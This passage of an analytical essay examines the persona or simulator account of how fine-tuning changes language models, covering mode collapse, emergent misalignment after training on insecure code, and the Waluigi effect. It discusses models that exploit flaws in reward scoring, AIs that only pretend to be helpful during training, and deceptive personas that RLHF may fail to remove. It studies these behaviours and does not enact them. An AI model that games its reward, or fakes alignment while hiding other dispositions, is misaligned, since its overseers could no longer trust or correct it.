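On the many-authors reading, each example may have a different author, and the model learns what proportion of the texts each character writes. For any example xᵢ, Bayes' rule gives each character a share of responsibility, π(c | xᵢ), which is the probability that this character wrote it. The new weight is the average share:

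π′(c) = [π(c | x₁) + π(c | x₂) + … + π(c | xₙ)] / n.

Since the shares were calculated with the old weights, the model has to recalculate them and average again until the weights stop changing. Statisticians use this procedure, called expectation–maximisation, to find the proportions that make the data most probable.

In the earlier example, the honest mechanic starts with a weight of 90 percent and inflates the bill in 1 percent of his emails, while the crook starts with a weight of 10 percent and inflates it in 25 percent. Of the 100 emails in the fine-tuning data, 13 inflate the bill. On the one-author reading, the odds in favour of the crook become about five million to one, so the model becomes almost entirely the crook. On the many-authors reading, one round of averaging raises the crook's weight from 10 to 16 percent. Further rounds bring it to 50 percent, where it stays, because an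 equal mixture of the two characters inflates the bill in 13 percent of emails.

The readings agree if there is only one example and one round of averaging, since both are then ordinary Bayes' rule. Given enough examples or enough rounds, both also move a character's weight towards one if that character fits every example better than any other. They disagree about mixed data, and about data that several characters explain about equally well.

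Ordinary supervised training is closer to the many-authors reading. Korbak and colleagues note that it minimises the divergence of the model from the training data, which is the KL divergence in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF. If training could change only the character weights, the penalty of −log q for each example would move each weight towards that character's average share of responsibility for the examples, and the weight would stop changing once the two were equal. Developers also usually run through a dataset several times, and real models keep changing over repeated passes. This fits the many-authors reading, on which each pass brings the weights nearer to their final proportions. On the one-author reading, a second pass should have no effect, because the same examples give no new evidence about who wrote them.

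The informal accounts nevertheless tend to use the one-author reading. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data*, a post from 2026, describes a hypothetical model that instruction training has made confident of being a good AI. In later reward training, the model produces answers that exploit flaws in the scoring. Good AIs rarely do that, so the model concludes that it must be some other character. It is inferring a single identity from everything it has seen so far. This reading may be right if the network has learned from pretraining that long runs of similar documents usually share an author, but neither formula includes that fact about the network.

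### Which condition the model learns

A reward or a dataset also seldom fits just one condition. Jermyn's example is a model rewarded for cheerful text. It might learn that people are kinder than they appeared in its pretraining data, and then describe strangers helping each other more often. It might instead learn that the law restricts what anyone may write down. That would also make cheerful text more likely, but it implies a society with little trust, so the model would describe strangers helping each other less often.

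Hubinger and colleagues apply the point to the Assistant. Training for helpfulness could produce the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both characters write the same answers during training. In the notation used here, if both give the data the same likelihood, training doesn't change the ratio of their weights. If the pretrained model gives honest helpers ten times the weight of pretenders, the fine-tuned model will too, even after a million examples that both were equally likely to write.

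This makes the result depend heavily on the prior, which nobody chose and nobody can read off directly. The post on synthetic data argues that an AI that is good but exploits its scoring is very rare in human writing, whereas evil AIs are common, so evidence that a model is exploiting its scoring will move it towards evil. The post therefore proposes adding text about the rarer character to the pretraining data. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested working on the likelihood instead. If developers set the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that an answer has some definite property, they at least know which observation the reward stands for. Bounding the reward also limits how far any update can go.

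### Where training departs from conditioning

All of this assumes that training comes close to the optimum that Korbak and colleagues derived. One reason to doubt this is that developers often use a weak KL penalty or none. As β approaches zero, the likelihood becomes infinitely sharp, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as treating the reward as absolute truth. They argue that developers usually stop training before the model has moved very far, which restrains it much as a penalty would, and that the standard training algorithm also limits the size of each step. They cite experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty improved real quality no more than stopping early did. But they admit that the theorem probably doesn't hold for these substitutes.

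A positive penalty keeps every text possible, but the model can still collapse in practice. With β = 0.1, the most cautious reply in the garage table gets 99.99 percent of the probability and "Ignore it" gets about one in 80 million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every text stays possible, but its conclusion that the model therefore cannot collapse is too strong.

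Real networks can also do worse than the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that mark each answer as valid or invalid, in the case where no setting of the network's parameters matches P* exactly and training can only approximate it. When β is small, even a slight advantage in the share of valid answers outweighs any loss of resemblance to the starting model, so a network that repeats a few valid answers scores better than one that keeps its variety but makes occasional mistakes. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both directions of the KL divergence during training. A larger penalty sharply reduced the direction used in the penalty, which mostly discourages new behavior. The opposite direction, which is large when the model has stopped writing things it used to write, fell much more slowly, so the penalty does little to preserve old behavior.

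In language models, this narrowing is called mode collapse, and its best-known description predates all these papers. In late 2022, janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Asked whether bugs are real, the fine-tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one answer to the question, often giving the next token a probability above 99 percent. Asked for a random whole number up to 100, davinci spread its guesses fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. It favoured the highest number even when the prompt attributed the result to a fair die. When janus edited the model's answers partway through, they usually returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word.

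Some readers suggested that the fine-tuned model was merely sampling more conservatively, as lowering a setting called temperature would make it do. Janus raised the temperature to 1.4, with little effect, and then to 1.9, which made the text incoherent. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's output distribution in a more complicated way.

Pure reweighting has trouble explaining this. A model that had given all its weight to one truthful character would still report each roll of a fair die equally often, because a truthful character would. The loss of variety within a character's answers looks more like a change in the character itself, which is the right bracket in the formula above. Janus remarked that the collapsed model resembled a goal-directed agent more than a simulator, but did not claim to know what that meant.

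The post's original title blamed RLHF, but janus later reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks. Much of the earlier discussion had assumed that RLHF was responsible. If anything, the correction makes the conditioning view harder to defend, because supervised fine-tuning was the method that looked most like an extension of pretraining. However, the supervised training may have copied the collapse from other models. A commenter relayed a remark by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models.

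People continued to disagree about whether RLHF causes more mode collapse than other fine-tuning. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more collapse in text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF, than in models that were, some of which gave more varied output than their base models. A reader commenting under the same post had the opposite impression of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. Janus also retells a story from Paul Christiano, who led early RLHF research at OpenAI. His team had trained a model too hard to write positive text, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

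Hubinger and colleagues accept that mode collapse is a departure from the theorem, and perhaps a sign of others. They argue that it happens because pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything people write, whereas RLHF penalizes it for writing anything people dislike. A model that only ever writes one good story therefore does badly in pretraining but well in RLHF. They don't think the collapse is necessarily dangerous, since base models often write things that no human would. As evidence for the conditioning hypothesis, they point out that larger models in Gao's experiments mostly started with higher real quality and did not gain much more from training than smaller ones. This is what one would expect if pretraining supplies the prior, though they concede that other theories might predict it too.

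The most fundamental objection is that gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters, is not limited to selecting among existing characters. It can make any change to the parameters that reduces the loss. Janus reproduces summaries from an OpenAI model that developers had trained too hard against a reward learned from human ratings. The summaries all follow one strange template and contain the apparently new word "thoghtwise". It seems unlikely that any author in the pretraining data wrote like that.

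A defender can correctly answer that the pretrained model gave even this template some tiny probability, so a strong enough reward could have picked it out. But the general formula excludes very little. Any fine-tuned model P′ that writes only texts the pretrained model P₀ could have written is exactly the optimum for the reward r(x) = β · log(P′(x)/P₀(x)). In this sense, every such model is a result of conditioning, even if its training went badly wrong. The claim that fine-tuning is conditioning is informative only when it limits the possible updates, for instance by requiring that a few character weights account for the changes on many different subjects.

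### Testing the Bayesian description

The most precise test of such a limited claim uses prompts rather than fine-tuning. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked small chat models whether they would say certain statements, after showing them up to 128 earlier answers by a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state to push it towards a persona. Their statistical model has two candidates, the persona and everything else. The log odds of the persona are the sum of a prior term, which steering shifts, and an evidence term, which grows with the number of examples. For the main chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the chat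 model's actual probabilities.

This is impressive, but although the model behaves as if it were updating on evidence, it discounts later examples in a way that Bayes' rule alone doesn't explain. If every answer were independent evidence, the evidence term should grow in proportion to the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues have it grow more slowly, at a rate they fit to the data.

In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues extended the idea to fine-tuning in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They proposed that fine-tuning and the prompt each add a separate amount to the log-odds of a persona. They used harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as first-person answers that didn't give his name. About six of these facts in a prompt were enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as Hitler half the time. The model's answers to unrelated questions, such as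 what it would do as ruler of the world, became worse as its identity changed.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts and tried to undo the effect with prompts full of ordinary AI answers. After two passes through the data, the model gave Hitler's identity 71 percent of the time, and the prompts recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment on the unrelated questions. After five passes, the identity rate was 99 percent and the prompts recovered only 14 percent. Berczi and colleagues write that the persona "crystallises", but simple addition in log-odds would produce much the same pattern. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds lowers a rate of 71 percent to 25 percent, but a rate of 99 percent only to 93 percent. The rise from 71 to 99 percent on the same 90 facts is also hard to explain on the one-author reading, since a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from rereading them.

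Other results fit less well. In the early checkpoints, the first few ordinary AI answers made the model identify as Hitler more often, when counter-evidence should have made it do so less often. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the question-and-answer format cued what the model had learned from its fine-tuning data. Prompts built from three other datasets used in earlier fine-tuning work (German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names) produced no shift, even with 90 examples. If prompting and fine-tuning moved the same quantity, data that shift the model through one should generally shift it through the other, allowing for differences in strength. The team has not yet fitted the two effects jointly, so the idea that they add together is still a proposal.

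Evidence from inside a network is mixed as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes a model broadly. One is that the model infers an author from its data, and the other is that the broad changes are a by-product of parameter changes that serve the narrow task. The test used one 14-billion-parameter model and the same insecure code under two framings, one of which presented the code as teaching material for a security course. If the model infers an author, the effect of training should depend on the framing. It did at the first training step, which moved the model slightly more towards harmful answers on unrelated questions when the code had no innocent explanation. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect that both framings shared, and a training step on harmless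 chat pointed towards harmful answers even more than the insecure code did when only the direction of the steps was compared.

The strongest version of the inference account predicts a direction in which the network's persona can change with almost no loss of performance. Nadaf looked for one and found none. The persona directions were about seven times stiffer than random ones, meaning that performance was more sensitive to changes along them. Nadaf also compared the fine-tuned models' written answers after training and found that the teaching material had done at least as much harm as the plain insecure code. The small effect in the first step had not led to the expected difference in behaviour, at least in a model of this size.

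Other work suggests that fine-tuning may not be a single kind of update. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers applied to a network's internal state, to test what models represent as true. Fine-tuning a model to speak as a particular character hardly changed what it represented as true, even when the performance was fluent, but emergent misalignment changed it well beyond the subject of the training data. A defender of reweighting could say that an actor playing a villain and an actual villain are different characters, and that each kind of training selects one of them. However, the formulas above don't predict which data would select which character.

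*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that harmful fine-tuning shifts weight towards darker characters but argues that it also damages the mechanism that simulates characters. In its experiments, models answer questionnaires in the role of various people, before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only reweighted characters, giving a villain more weight should leave the others unchanged, and a prompt that describes one of them clearly enough should still get the model to simulate that character as well as before.

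## What the view implies for narrow malicious data

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model only on code with hidden security holes. Predicting from the simulator view that the model will then give harmful answers about medicine requires four premises.

1. The model represents characters whose traits go together, so an author who plants security holes is also likelier to do harm in other ways.
2. Fine-tuning raises the weight of the characters that make the training data likely.
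3. A malicious character makes this code likelier than its rivals do.
4. The model uses the same character weights for every subject, so training on coding requests also changes its other answers.

Anyone who accepts all four claims must expect misbehaviour on prompts that have nothing to do with code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes chat models in similar terms, though it was written after the first experiments. Its method is to ask, for each training example, what sort of character would give this answer to this request. That is a good question, but it makes it easy to miss several places where the argument can fail.

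### The argument with numbers

Suppose four characters are candidates for the role of the Assistant: a helpful expert, a careless novice, a security teacher who writes flawed code for exercises, and a saboteur. The training data consist of ordinary coding requests, each answered with insecure code. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Character | Weight before training | Chance of an insecure answer | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
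|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 0.90 | 0.001 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Careless novice | 0.07 | 0.02 | 31% | 6.5% |
| Security teacher | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4% | 0.5% |
| Saboteur | 0.01 | 0.2 | 44% | 93% |

The new weights follow from Bayes' rule. The expert starts with 90 times the saboteur's weight but is 200 times less likely to write an insecure answer, so a single example puts the saboteur ahead of the expert. The novice is then the only serious rival, and the second example favours the saboteur over the novice by ten to one.

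Suppose that when asked a medical question, the saboteur gives a harmful answer 30 percent of the time, the novice 2 percent, and the other two 0.1 percent. Before training, the model gives a harmful answer about 0.5 percent of the time. This rises to 14 percent after one insecure example and 28 percent after two. It can never pass 30 percent, however long the training lasts, because even the saboteur gives harmful answers only that often. A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret. If 6 percent of answers are harmful, a fifth of the weight may be on this saboteur, or all of it may be on one that gives harmful answers only 6 percent of the time.

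The same code has a different effect if each request says that it is for a security class, because a helpful expert would then supply the insecure code too. If the expert, the teacher and the saboteur each have a likelihood of 0.2 and the novice stays at 0.02, the saboteur's weight is 1.07 percent after one example and 1.08 percent after a thousand. The training is evidence that the Assistant complies with such requests, which was already true of nearly everyone on the list. The analogy in Anthropic's *persona selection model* is the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play.

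This result depends on the three likelihoods being equal, and even a small difference can change it. If the saboteur complied with a probability of 0.21 and the others with 0.2, each example would multiply the odds in the saboteur's favour by 1.05. If a single author wrote the whole dataset, 93 examples would be enough to make the saboteur as probable as the expert and the teacher combined. A stated purpose should certainly weaken the effect, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the effect disappears.

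### What else a saboteur does

The prediction that a model trained to plant security holes will also give dangerous medical advice assumes that the two behaviours belong to the same bundle of traits in human writing. There is some evidence for bundles this wide. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on one set of facts made a model more truthful about unrelated facts, as if training had moved it towards a generally truthful character.

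Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of the opposite bundle. They identified internal features that drive misbehaviour in fine-tuned models, then searched a million documents from an open pretraining collection for text connected with those features. The search repeatedly returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This fits the idea that the model's bad characters come from human writing, particularly melodrama.

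But saboteurs also appear in other kinds of writing. A spy who builds a flaw into a weapons system is usually a good colleague in every other way, since an openly malicious spy gets caught. The defendant in a court case about deleted company files may have had a quarrel only with that employer. If figures like these outnumber the all-round villains, a model that has completely adopted the part of a saboteur will still give sound advice about a headache. The premise about correlated traits is surely true in general, but applying it to this pair of traits is a guess about what the training text contains, and nobody can check that guess by reflecting on what real saboteurs are like.

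*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is a change of character rather than a set of separate errors. Its main reason is that fine-tuning changed behavior coherently across many contexts while general abilities survived, whereas a damaged model should also get worse at ordinary tasks. However, the training data in those experiments already expressed a whole character, while a file of insecure code shows only one trait, so the rest of the character has to come from the model.

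### How much evidence a dataset supplies

The previous section's doubts about whether fine-tuning raises the weight of likely characters still apply here. A commenter under *The Persona Selection Model* suggests asking how many bits of evidence it would take to make a model accept a given hypothesis, where one bit doubles the odds. In the worked case, the saboteur needs 6.5 bits to catch up with the expert, and one insecure answer supplies 7.6.

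According to Nadaf, the original insecure-code experiment used 6,000 examples. With the likelihoods in the table, they provide about 46,000 bits of evidence for the saboteur over the expert. Even if the saboteur had started with odds of one to a googol, 44 examples would have been enough to make it as likely as the expert. So on the one-author reading, if every answer in a large dataset is insecure, the prior hardly matters compared with which character makes those answers most likely.

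The weights shift much more slowly on the many-authors reading, in which each example may come from a different character. The saboteur's share of responsibility is 44 percent for every insecure answer in the table, so the average over 6,000 answers is also 44 percent. Recalculating with the new weights raises it to 93 percent. Each pass over the whole dataset moves the weights only as far as one example does on the one-author reading, but the weights end up in the same place.

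If only some of the answers were insecure, the end results would differ too, as they did for the garage's emails. Real training may not follow either reading exactly. The same commenter thinks fine-tuning approximates Bayesian reasoning but usually gives each new document more influence than a pretraining document had.

### Malice or incompetence

In a comment on *The Persona Selection Model*, a reader pointed out that most insecure code comes from people who don't know any better, and questioned whether the simulator view had explained anything. If the models had stayed well-behaved after training on insecure code, the reader wrote, the view's supporters could have given an equally plausible explanation: secure code is hard to write, the typical author of insecure code is a decent person with little training, and the model has correctly become more like that person. The reader asked for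 surprising predictions made in advance.

One of the post's authors replied that the code doesn't look like the work of a decent person with little training, because it answers an ordinary request by adding a vulnerability for no apparent reason. The author found it implausible that, in pretraining text, such behaviour is associated more with good intentions than with sarcasm, edginess or malice. The author also admitted that a null result would not have seemed like strong evidence against the view, although it would have been "insane" to count it as evidence in favour.

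The two then argued about the data. The reader pointed out that developers write code open to SQL injection every day, letting a user type database commands into a form and have the program run them. Old code and code for private use are full of such holes. People who are tired of error messages also type "chmod 777", a command that lets every user read, change and run a file. This habit is so common that some programs won't use a secret key until its owner has restricted access to it.

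The author estimated that about a sixth of the insecure examples insert "chmod 777" unprompted. An example chosen at random from the rest was a web app for entering symptoms, medical history and insurance details. The user supplies a template with a gap, and the answer fills it with a call to "marshal.loads", a Python function whose documentation warns in a large red box against using it on untrusted data. In every example, the answer adds only a few lines to the template, and those lines contain a vulnerability. The author thought the SQL injection example was unusually realistic, and that the original paper probably displayed it for that reason.

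The reader also argued from base rates. If bad engineers vastly outnumber competent attackers, the author of a piece of insecure code is still very unlikely to be malicious. A model that stayed harmless 99 percent of the time would then confirm the view. Emergent misalignment would contradict it, because it would imply that nearly everyone who writes insecure code is malicious.

The author answered that only the change matters. Broadly malicious behaviour is quite rare even in the misaligned models, but the claim is that it is more common than before training. This answer is right, but the author supported it by saying both sides agreed that someone who writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious than not. This seems to be a slip. The reader had just denied that claim, and the argument needs only the weaker one that malicious people write insecure code more often than other people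 do.

The worked case shows why the weaker claim is enough. If the novice leaves security holes as often as the saboteur plants them, with a likelihood of 0.2 for both, no amount of data can change the ratio between them, which stays at seven novices to one saboteur. But the data still eliminate the expert, who had 90 percent of the weight, and the novice and the saboteur divide that weight between them. The saboteur's share rises from 1 percent to 12.5 percent. With the earlier figures for medical questions, harmful answers become ten times as common, at about 5.5 percent.

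The result changes if novices leave these holes more often than saboteurs plant them. If the novice's likelihood is 0.3, the saboteur's weight still rises to 8 percent after one example, because the expert's weight drops so much. It then falls with each further example and is below its original 1 percent after seven. The number of bad engineers therefore affects how fast the weights move, but in a large dataset the outcome depends on which character is most likely to write this code every time. A novice forgets about permissions now and then, so someone who adds a vulnerability to every answer, whatever the task, looks much more like a saboteur, and the post's argument is the stronger one for this dataset.

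*The Persona Selection Model* lists three possible characters: the writer of the code may be malicious, may enjoy subverting whatever the user wants, or may be sarcastic all the time. These characters would behave differently on other questions. A sarcastic one might praise a dictator when asked about dinner guests but would be less likely to present a false dosage as serious advice. The answers in the training data contain only code, which does little to distinguish these characters.

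The reader's complaint about hindsight is harder to answer. The reader argued that supporters would also have updated towards the view if no misalignment had appeared, and that only a prediction written down beforehand could show otherwise. Part of the author's defence was that emergent misalignment had moved the author, and many others who had been sceptical, towards thinking in terms of personas, so the post was not a search for evidence to fit an existing belief. That is to their credit, but it also means that they had not been confident enough in the view to expect the result.

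The admission about null results is less damaging than it sounds, because observing emergent misalignment can be strong evidence for the view even if not observing it would have been only weak evidence against it. Suppose that people who held the view would have given emergent misalignment a 40 percent chance, and that people who didn't would have given it 2 percent. Observing it then favours the view by 20 to 1. Not observing it would have counted against the view by only 0.98 to 0.6, or about 1.6 to 1. But nobody can honestly reconstruct the 40 percent figure once they know the result.

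A cleaner example from the same exchange was that training a model to use archaic bird names should make it act as if it lived in the nineteenth century, since most people who used those names did. The author couldn't see how anyone would have presented a failed prediction there as a success. The reader agreed that it was harder, and could only suggest that the internet might contain an obscure modern community that uses old bird names for fun and outweighs everything that survives from the 1800s.

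### Malicious only when coding

The saboteur's weight of 0.01 could be split between two characters. One, with weight 0.009, is malicious in everything. The other, with weight 0.001, plants security holes in code but is otherwise honest, kind and careful. If both are equally likely to write each insecure answer, training leaves their ratio at nine to one, just as it couldn't separate the honest helper from the pretender. The prior alone then determines whether the model turns bad everywhere or only in code.

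But the prior decides the outcome only if the likelihoods are exactly equal. If the narrow saboteur is 1 percent more likely than the all-round one to write each answer, then on the one-author reading the two become equally probable after 221 examples, and the remaining thousands make the narrow character overwhelmingly probable. There is some reason to expect such a difference. The request in the comment thread ends by telling the assistant to respond only with code, and it does. Someone who follows instructions faithfully except for planting security holes fits that format well, while an all-round villain might sometimes ignore the instruction, gloat or make a joke. The simulator view by itself is compatible with either outcome.

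*The Persona Selection Model* explicitly allows for this, since it doesn't claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context. Commenters on the post noted that it is very easy to train a model to switch personas on a cue, and one of them called such switching a language that the base model "already speaks very well". That seems right, since human writing often describes people who are ruthless at work and gentle at home.

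Some training sets clearly favour the narrow character. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a set of recipes that contain poisonous ingredients if and only if they also contain fish or seafood. An all-round poisoner would have poisoned the other dishes too, so the harmless recipes are strong evidence against that character. The same reasoning applies if the insecure code is accompanied by harmless answers on other subjects. At the 30 percent rate of harmful medical answers used above, seven harmless medical answers would overturn the all-round saboteur's nine-to-one advantage. A dataset of only code provides no such evidence, and something other than the data has to favour the broad character.

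Simplicity is one possible reason. "Bad" is a shorter description than "bad at coding but good otherwise", and a network that has to estimate the weights of characters from their parts may give the shorter description more weight. Another commenter under *The Persona Selection Model* adds that training changes the parameters as little as it can while fitting the data, so it should arrive at a character that is both common in the pretraining text and close to where the model started. On this account, training produces the all-round villain because it is the nearest common character who writes such code. This could well be true, but "nearest" here means nearest for gradient descent, which can't be measured by thinking about characters, so the claim is now about the layout of the network rather than the meaning of the data.

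Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) cite work by Soligo and others in which models reached the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. They also tried several training schedules on risky financial advice and found none that taught the advice equally well with less harm elsewhere. Both results suggest that training favors the broad solution. Neither shows that this involves characters, because any solution that reuses what the network has already learned could be easier to learn than one that needs a new exception for code.

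The most direct evidence for shared weights comes from a model not yet fine-tuned on harmful data. Nadaf had a chat model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal state reflected the described speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference for each. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

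A style difference, such as formal versus casual, gave an even higher overlap of 0.80, so character is not the only thing with a direction shared across subjects. But the directions for character were mostly distinct from those for style. The network thus seems to use much the same internal signal for a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor, and the argument depends on this. However, recklessness is not malice, and the signal may not come from human writing at all, because a chat model has been through a lot of training after pretraining. A shared signal also does not show whether training on code would strengthen the signal for every subject or only when code appears in the prompt.

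Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on web documents about villains didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs built from the same content did. A defender of the view can explain that a story about a villain is evidence about who writes stories, while a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant. But this explanation gives up the idea that a single set of weights over characters applies to everything the model writes. The network must have at least one set for the Assistant and another for the writers of ordinary documents, and if it can have two, it could have a third for coding.

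### Six implications

An implication is firm here if it follows from correlated characters and Bayesian reweighting, without further assumptions about how networks learn or what their training text contains.

1. Narrow malicious data cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. This needs two added assumptions: that saboteurs in human writing tend to be bad all round, and that the Assistant's weights are the same for every subject. Repeated failures to find any spread, in models that had clearly learned to plant security holes, would count against it. The explanation would also suffer if harmless data spread misbehaviour just as well. Zhang and colleagues report some broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted Stack Overflow answers about chemistry, though the most downvoted answers caused more. Any such test has to separate malice from a general loss of ability, which is why *Not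 All Misalignment Is Alike* reports capability and coherence alongside misbehaviour.

2. An innocent stated purpose weakens the effect. This is firm, as long as the purpose really makes good characters more willing to write the code. The stronger claim that the effect disappears needs near-equal likelihoods. Broad harm that stayed just as great when every request asked for insecure code would be a serious problem for the view, and Nadaf's failure to find the expected difference in one model's written answers is a small instance of it. In *Conditional misalignment*, training with requests of this kind sometimes left misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed but that returned when prompts contained cues from the training data. Equal likelihoods would not lead anyone to expect that.

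3. The content of the misbehaviour follows correlations in the pretraining text. The general claim is firm, but any specific forecast needs knowledge of those correlations, and intuition about real saboteurs is a poor substitute. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* proposed a way to control them. Researchers would first train a model on invented documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and about another called Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch painting and the beach. They would then train it only to like the beach. Both football and basketball should become more popular, in proportion to how many documents describe each assistant. If changing the number of documents made no difference, the view would have lost its main source of predictions.

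4. The effect also occurs in base models. This is about as firm as the argument for chat models, because the characters come from pretraining and the argument never uses the fact that someone later trained the model to be helpful. Its size is another matter. A base model gives the helpful expert less weight to begin with, so it may misbehave fairly often before any harmful training, and only the change from that starting point is informative. If the same data changed chat models but left base models exactly as they were, the cause would have to be something that chat training had added.

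5. Misbehaviour is more common on prompts that resemble the training data. This needs an added assumption, since an all-round saboteur with the same weight everywhere has no reason to behave worse when a medical question happens to look like a coding request. It follows if some of the weight goes to characters who are malicious only in certain settings. A rate of misbehaviour that had nothing to do with resemblance would count against such characters, though not against the simpler all-round kind. Zhang and colleagues found that the more a test prompt overlapped with the training prompts inside the network, the more similarly fine-tuning had shifted the two. Ordinary theories of learning lead to the same expectation without mentioning characters. They would gain ground if superficial features explained most of the variation, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces one apparently instant recovery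 from misalignment largely to a difference in the length of the responses.

6. One character takes over almost completely. On the one-author reading this is close to certain after thousands of examples, and on the many-authors reading it follows only if one character fits nearly all the data best. The overall rate of harmful answers can't test it, because a restrained saboteur with all the weight and an extreme one with little weight may produce the same rate. Long conversations can. If the model were still divided between an expert and a villain, a harmful first answer would be evidence for the villain, and the next answer in that conversation would be much likelier to be harmful as well. If a single restrained saboteur had taken over, the first answer would reveal nothing new about who was speaking, and the next would be harmful about as often as before. Strong persistence within conversations,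 after training on thousands of uniformly insecure answers, would therefore count against a takeover.

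## What simulator writers predicted before 2025

The reader who complained about hindsight under *The Persona Selection Model* wanted predictions made in advance. Simulator writers had nearly two and a half years to predict emergent misalignment, from janus's essay in September 2022 to the first report of it in February 2025.

An explicit prediction of emergent misalignment would be that training a model on one kind of bad data, such as sabotaged code, will make it behave badly on subjects absent from the data. A warning that fine-tuning may generalise in unexpected ways, like Jermyn's about cheerful text, is weaker evidence of foresight because almost any surprising result would fit it. Some writers also made definite forecasts about other effects of fine-tuning, but whether or not they were right, those forecasts don't show that anyone predicted emergent misalignment.

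Janus's essay, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* and the long comment thread below the latter contain no explicit prediction of this kind. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues don't make one either in *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* about training methods. Scott Alexander's idea that training selects a character came close, but he applied it only to the trait being rewarded, as in his Darth Vader example. An overlooked comment elsewhere on the forums where these people wrote might contain such a prediction. Most of the researchers whom the experimenters surveyed also didn't foresee the result.

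### The Waluigi effect

This group's best-known forecast about fine-tuning comes from Nardo's essay "The Waluigi Effect", named after Luigi's spiteful rival in Nintendo's Mario games. According to the essay, once developers have trained a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it.

In Nardo's example, a chatbot called Bob is told in the prompt that he hates croissants, and he agrees and insults France. Someone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants but lives under a tyranny that forces him to hide it. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a "luigi" and the pretender a "waluigi". The dialogue fits both characters, so the model gives some weight to each.

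The essay gives three reasons to expect this, which Nardo regards as the same explanation in different words. First, people tend to write rules down where someone breaks them. A forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had a lot of it, so a model given the ban should raise its estimate that pink elephants will come up. Second, stories tend to pair heroes with contrasting villains. Third, the heroes' traits help predict the villain's. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family, and a viewer who has met them could partly guess the character of Cruella de Vil, who wants fur and money.

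The remaining argument is about how much information it takes to describe a character. Nardo measures this as −log₂ of the character's prior weight, so a character with a weight of one in a million takes about 20 bits. Most of those bits describe the traits, since politeness and deceit are complicated concepts. Specifying whether the character has a trait or its reverse may take only one more bit. The argument goes that once training has specified "polite, honest and helpful", the opposite character takes very little extra information to describe.

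A commenter objected that the length of a character's description depends on the language it is written in. For a language model the natural units are tokens, and a prompt that introduced Captain Picard of *Star Trek* took four. Making him evil took a fifth token, which isn't negligible. For some characters, the commenter added, the part of the description that makes them good or bad is longer than the rest.

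Even if opposites are easy to describe, training doesn't increase their weight unless they fit the training data. Suppose that before training, sincerely polite characters have 10 percent of the weight, rude characters who act politely while someone is grading them have 1 percent, and openly rude characters have the remaining 89 percent. If the training data are polite throughout, the weight of the openly rude characters falls to zero, leaving the sincere characters with about 91 percent and the pretenders with about 9 percent.

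The pretenders now have nine times their old weight, so in that sense Nardo is right that RLHF "selects for the waluigi along with the luigi". But the model used to be rude at least 89 percent of the time, and now it can be rude at most 9 percent of the time. Rudeness has become harder to elicit, whereas the Waluigi effect is the claim that it becomes easier. A commenter who found Nardo's framing "incredibly bizarre" made much the same point about ChatGPT, arguing that training had made it less often mean, which was why people noticed when somebody got it to be mean.

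Another commenter's version avoids this objection because it is about which bad characters remain after training, and doesn't require bad behaviour to become more common. The commenter argued that once a model has been helpful for a long time, the only characters left are those consistent with having been helpful, so if the model does turn harmful, the harm will be strange.

### Whether training can strengthen a character it never sees

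Nardo also drew the stronger conclusion that RLHF is "an irreparably inadequate solution" to the problem of making AI safe and probably makes a catastrophe more likely. Nardo argued that a good enough pretender never breaks character by admitting the truth, so it always gives the answers that raters want and RLHF can't remove it.

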